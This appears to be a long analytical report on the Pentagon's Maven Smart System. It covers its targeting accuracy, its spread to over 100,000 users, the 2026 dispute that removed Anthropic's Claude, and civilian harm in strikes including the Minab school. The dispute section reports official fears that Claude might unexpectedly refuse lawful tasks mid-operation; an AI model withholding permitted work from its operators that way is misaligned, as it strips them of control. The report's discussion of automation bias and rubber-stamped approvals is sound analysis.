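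These figures predate the language models and almost three years of further development. CSIS says that by all accounts MSS has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer accuracy rate. It also says that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be true, but CSIS cites no test that compares the quality of decisions with and without the system.

In exercises in late 2023, Central Command staff tried an AI "recommendation engine" that proposed the order in which to attack targets and the best weapon for each. Moore said such systems "frequently fell short" of humans at both tasks. She gave no scores, but her verdict is credible because she was otherwise promoting the technology. MSS now ranks weapons for strikes as a standard feature. Without published test results, it is unclear whether the algorithm has become much better since then or commanders find a mediocre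 ranking useful as a starting point.

The most widely quoted result comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, where a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET traces the comparison to its own August 2024 study. The result is impressive, but an exercise is easier than a war, and the newer cell also benefited from twenty years of improvements in sensors and networks. The comparison covers how much work the cell did, and neither CSIS nor CSET's summary gives an error rate.

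Other claims about speed are larger but less well supported. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming eight-hour working days, that is a thousandfold cut in labour, ten times the saving in the Army exercise. If his figure is right, the one planner has an average of about 14 seconds for each strike.

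The way the Army developed MSS probably explains some of its success. The 18th Airborne Corps put operators and software engineers together so that users could get faults fixed quickly, and CSET recommends that other commands copy this. Central Command spent about a year on digital exercises before it began using Maven's detections in operations, after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Moore called the move "pretty seamless". The exercises were close to the testing in the responsible-AI requirements. There is no sign that they held the system back, and they seem to have helped Central Command move faster when the need came.

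### From one programme to the whole force

Maven began under the Pentagon's intelligence office. In 2022 the Biden administration split it between the NGA, which took the computer-vision work, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for MSS licences and managed the text-based functions. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

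On 9 March 2026, during the war against Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Eight days before that deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as an instruction. Feinberg also gave officials 30 days to move all oversight of MSS to the Chief Digital and AI Office. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

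MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, linked the latest growth to the Iran war. But Palantir says the number of users had already been doubling every six months for more than two years, and at that rate January's 50,000 would have grown to about 126,000 by September. Unless the actual September figure was well above 100,000, the war did not speed up adoption. It may have kept growth from slowing as the number of users rose.

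The Marine Corps extended access further on 1 October 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new licence lets authorised personnel at every level of the units it covers get accounts. Many of these people will never choose a target, since MSS also holds troop records and supply data. The number of accounts is therefore a measure of how widely the software has spread, not of how many people use it to plan strikes.

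People working to expand such systems complain mainly about data and computing. CSET studied the use of similar software for ammunition supply and daily air mission planning, and found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Mazol named secure computing power as one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because security rules prevent the department from training models on classified data in commercial data centres. These rules slow military AI, but they exist to protect secrets and are separate from the responsible-AI requirements.

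### Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Maven has twice lost a supplier over the supplier's ethical objections. In Google's case, employees protested that they did not want to contribute to military AI and intelligence work. Google declined to renew its contract in 2018, and Palantir took over the work shortly afterwards. The change may have delayed the programme by some months, though CSIS does not say how long. It happened about five years before Central Command used Maven's detections in operations, and it left the programme with a more committed supplier.

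By the time talks with Anthropic broke down, the military and its suppliers had built Claude deeply into their systems. The company had relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Those bans conflicted with Hegseth's January order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

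The Pentagon's case was partly practical. A senior official told Axios that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use with a company or to find Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the restrictions because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon had accepted these terms earlier, which weakens its claim that they were unworkable. Still, a commander has good reason to worry about a tool that might fail to carry out a lawful order in the middle of an operation.

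Courts have split over whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending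 on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and MSS had no ready substitute for Claude. To replace it, engineers had to remove each connection separately, and any new model had to pass strict security reviews. Users also had to get used to a different model's mistakes. The Marine Corps' project director told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that the Corps was planning to use MSS without Claude by 20 March.

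The Pentagon had ordered the removal of all Anthropic products by 2 September, 180 days after 6 March. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department therefore missed its deadline, though on Michael's account Maven met it. He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Sankar said in October that the change had not affected operations.

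Both men had reasons to play down any trouble, since Michael was defending the Pentagon's decision and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models. But the dispute plausibly delayed MSS very little. The detections, the map and the tools for ordering strikes all predate Claude, and the number of users roughly doubled during the year of the dispute. Anthropic's restrictions did not obviously limit MSS either, because a person orders each strike. US forces reportedly used Claude through MSS in the war with Iran, which began two days after Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms. Any disruption came from the Pentagon's decision to remove a model that was still working.

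## Maven in air strikes, from Iraq and Syria in 2024 to Iran in 2026

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack that killed three US service members at a base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore of Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped narrow down the targets for those strikes and find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Central Command said it had destroyed several of these launchers and vessels. The military had already acknowledged using such software for intelligence, but Moore's remarks were the clearest confirmation yet that US forces had used it to find targets they then hit.

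Moore said that the software looked for possible targets but did not verify them or release weapons. People constantly checked its recommendations, she said, and "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." That is believable when a label is plainly wrong, but less so when the software correctly labels a building whose use has changed, or a car with a bystander next to it. Moore did not say how often her colleagues rejected a recommendation.

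### A civilian death in Iraq

One of the strikes that night hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The monitoring group Airwars identified him in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. The Pentagon had accepted that the strikes killed one civilian and had sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence, but his brother said they received no compensation. Other reports put the toll at up to three civilians and up to five medical workers from an Iranian-backed force that Iraq has partly absorbed into the state.

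When the reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true if the investigators never looked for AI, but in that case the first is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

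Moore's figure seems to cover the whole operation, so the strike on the car was probably among the 85. That doesn't establish that the software picked out the car, or that a software error killed al-Rawi. Perhaps an analyst found the car by other means, or perhaps the car was the right target and nobody noticed him beside it. But the Pentagon's 2020 principles call for AI that its personnel can audit, and two years after the strike the military could not tell reporters whether AI had helped select the target.

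### Targets struck and targets processed

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. In the first 24 hours, US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before MSS. By 31 March the Trump administration was claiming 11,000 targets, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Klare reports that the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, although news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

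These figures count targets that US forces struck, however they found them. Katrina Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI". Sources told the Washington Post that Maven, using Anthropic's Claude, had "suggested hundreds of targets" with coordinates and an order of priority. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes this passage. The Decoder later wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it may have confused the number suggested with the number struck.

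Manson has also reported that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). Processing a target presumably means the analysis done before anyone authorises a strike, and many processed targets are never struck. Over the first 38 days US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, or 7 per cent of the higher figure, so processing speed probably did not limit the campaign for long. By July Admiral Cooper of Central Command was reportedly warning Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

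### How much time reviewers might have

Arithmetic illustrates why critics worry about the higher capacity. If 20 reviewers were always on duty, about as many as in the Army's Scarlet Dragon targeting cell, they would have a combined 28,800 minutes of working time a day. The table divides that time by several rates. The highest comes from Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former head of the NGA, who said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

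| Targets a day | What the number measures | One person's time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Average struck in Iran over 38 days | About 85 minutes |
| 1,000 | Capacity before language models, and roughly the number struck on the first day | About 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | Capacity with language models | Under 6 minutes |
| 24,000 | Whitworth's hourly figure, kept up all day | 72 seconds |

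The real times could be much longer or shorter, because nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed targets in Iran. The NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, according to The New York Times (2026). With 200 reviewers on duty, even 5,000 targets a day would leave nearly an hour for each. But several people may need to check the same target, and reviewers have other work to do.

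The arithmetic also leaves out work done before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the United States has compiled lists of fixed targets over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers. Reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Many of the first day's targets, which included a school, may therefore have had years of review.

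### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The strike is the best-documented case of civilian harm in the war. According to Airwars, authorities said that US and Israeli attacks had killed more than 1,200 people across Iran by 10 March. That figure does not separate civilians from combatants, or deaths in strikes planned with Maven from deaths in other strikes.

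The most firmly reported cause is outdated data. The school shares a block with a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building was once part of the base. Satellite images show that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that the school had gained public entrances and a painted sports field. The DIA still labelled the building a military target in the records it gave Central Command, whose officers used them to create the coordinates. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings gave this account to The New York Times in March.

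An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. A letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Senator Kaine gives a slightly different account, in which the military did not heed the analyst's concerns and kept revalidating the school as a target. Better links between databases might have saved the school if nobody saw the note, but not if somebody saw it and did nothing.

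There is also evidence that senior commanders deliberately overrode a working safeguard. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that they had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The sources are anonymous.

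The evidence for an AI error is weaker. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials told The New York Times that was unlikely. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. He argues that AI might have caught the mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and even a web search would have turned up the school. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. His article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, which was too early to rule out an AI error.

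Other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. O'Connor writes that by November, several news reports had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Over-reliance would be a human failing as well as a technical one, because people would have trusted a result they should have checked.

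Maven may also have been involved simply by storing the data. Intelligence agencies build their target databases on MSS, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official added that analysts may not review a target again until commanders consider striking it. The bypassed warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that platform was MSS, the software may have held both the wrong label and a warning that the label was out of date, but this would not show that an algorithm chose the school.

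The Pentagon's own inquiry could settle much of this, but the department has not released it. A general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and a US official told Cohen that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. As of early July, leaders had also not ordered the detailed DIA review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. The same official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. Central Command restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, so commanders still ordering strikes may not have been able to learn from it. The findings remained unpublished on 26 November, O'Connor reported.

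The strike could be unlawful even though it was unintended. Human Rights Watch argued that the military's preliminary findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, which require attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In judging whether the military took feasible precautions, the bypassed warnings matter more than whether AI was involved, because the military could presumably have rechecked a fixed building before a planned attack.

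### Whether human approval is meaningful

The military's defence rests on Cooper's promise that humans make the final decisions. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the important question is whether AI supports or controls the steps leading to a strike. MSS is acceptable by that test because a person orders each strike.

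Supporters also argue that better information makes strikes more precise. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, thought that US forces had accurate weapons but often lacked the intelligence to aim them well. A case from the war in Ukraine, which Manson described to Democracy Now!, provides some support. US personnel identified what they believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. A slower process might have missed it, because launchers move. Speed can also protect US troops. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

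These examples are better evidence of speed than of fewer civilian deaths. In one early case, Microsoft's algorithms for Maven could not distinguish the finer categories the Pentagon wanted, so the company reduced the categories to people and vehicles, which cannot help an operator tell a fighter from a child. The algorithms have improved since, but in the military's 2024 tests Maven was still less accurate than human analysts at identifying objects. Convincing evidence of precision would require comparing civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without MSS. The military would struggle to make that comparison if it cannot tell which strikes used AI, and it has cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

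Critics reply that a person can approve every strike without really deciding anything. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. GZERO Media reports that Manson met an Army artillery targeter who started out sceptical of the system but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is direct evidence that rubber-stamping can happen with US software, but it is one person's experience, and accepting a possible target is not the same as ordering a strike.

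Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to add nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". This account shows that a military can keep a human in the process while leaving that person almost nothing to do. Lavender is a different system used under another country's rules, so the account isn't evidence of what US reviewers did in Iran.

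Some critics infer too much from speed alone. A commentary published by RUSI, another British think tank, took Cooper's remark that AI turns hours of work into seconds as a sign that human deliberation had shrunk "to the vanishing point". But Cooper was talking about processes in general, and software that sorts data in seconds could leave people more time to think if commanders use the time saved to check targets rather than to strike more of them. On the first day in Iran, they struck about ten times as many targets as they could have before MSS, so they used at least some of that time to strike more.

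Testing has not resolved the dispute. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress or in a military hierarchy, where over-reliance is most dangerous. A useful test would plant known errors among the recommendations and measure how many of them reviewers caught when working at different speeds. If reviewers caught most of the errors with six minutes per target, the military's case would be much stronger.

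The Minab strike shows a weakness in both arguments. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. If so, the military kept Cooper's promise, but the strike still killed more than 150 people. Critics who blame a shortage of review time must still explain why the school stayed on the list for years before the war, when analysts had far more than six minutes. Militaries made similar errors before AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

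Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can make the same errors faster if it copies existing procedures. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He also says militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

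The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Automated checks could find every target whose images are years old, but commanders reportedly had warnings about stale intelligence in February and went ahead anyway. A system that blocked approval until someone had examined a recent image would be harder to bypass, though it would probably have reduced the number of targets US forces could strike on the first day.
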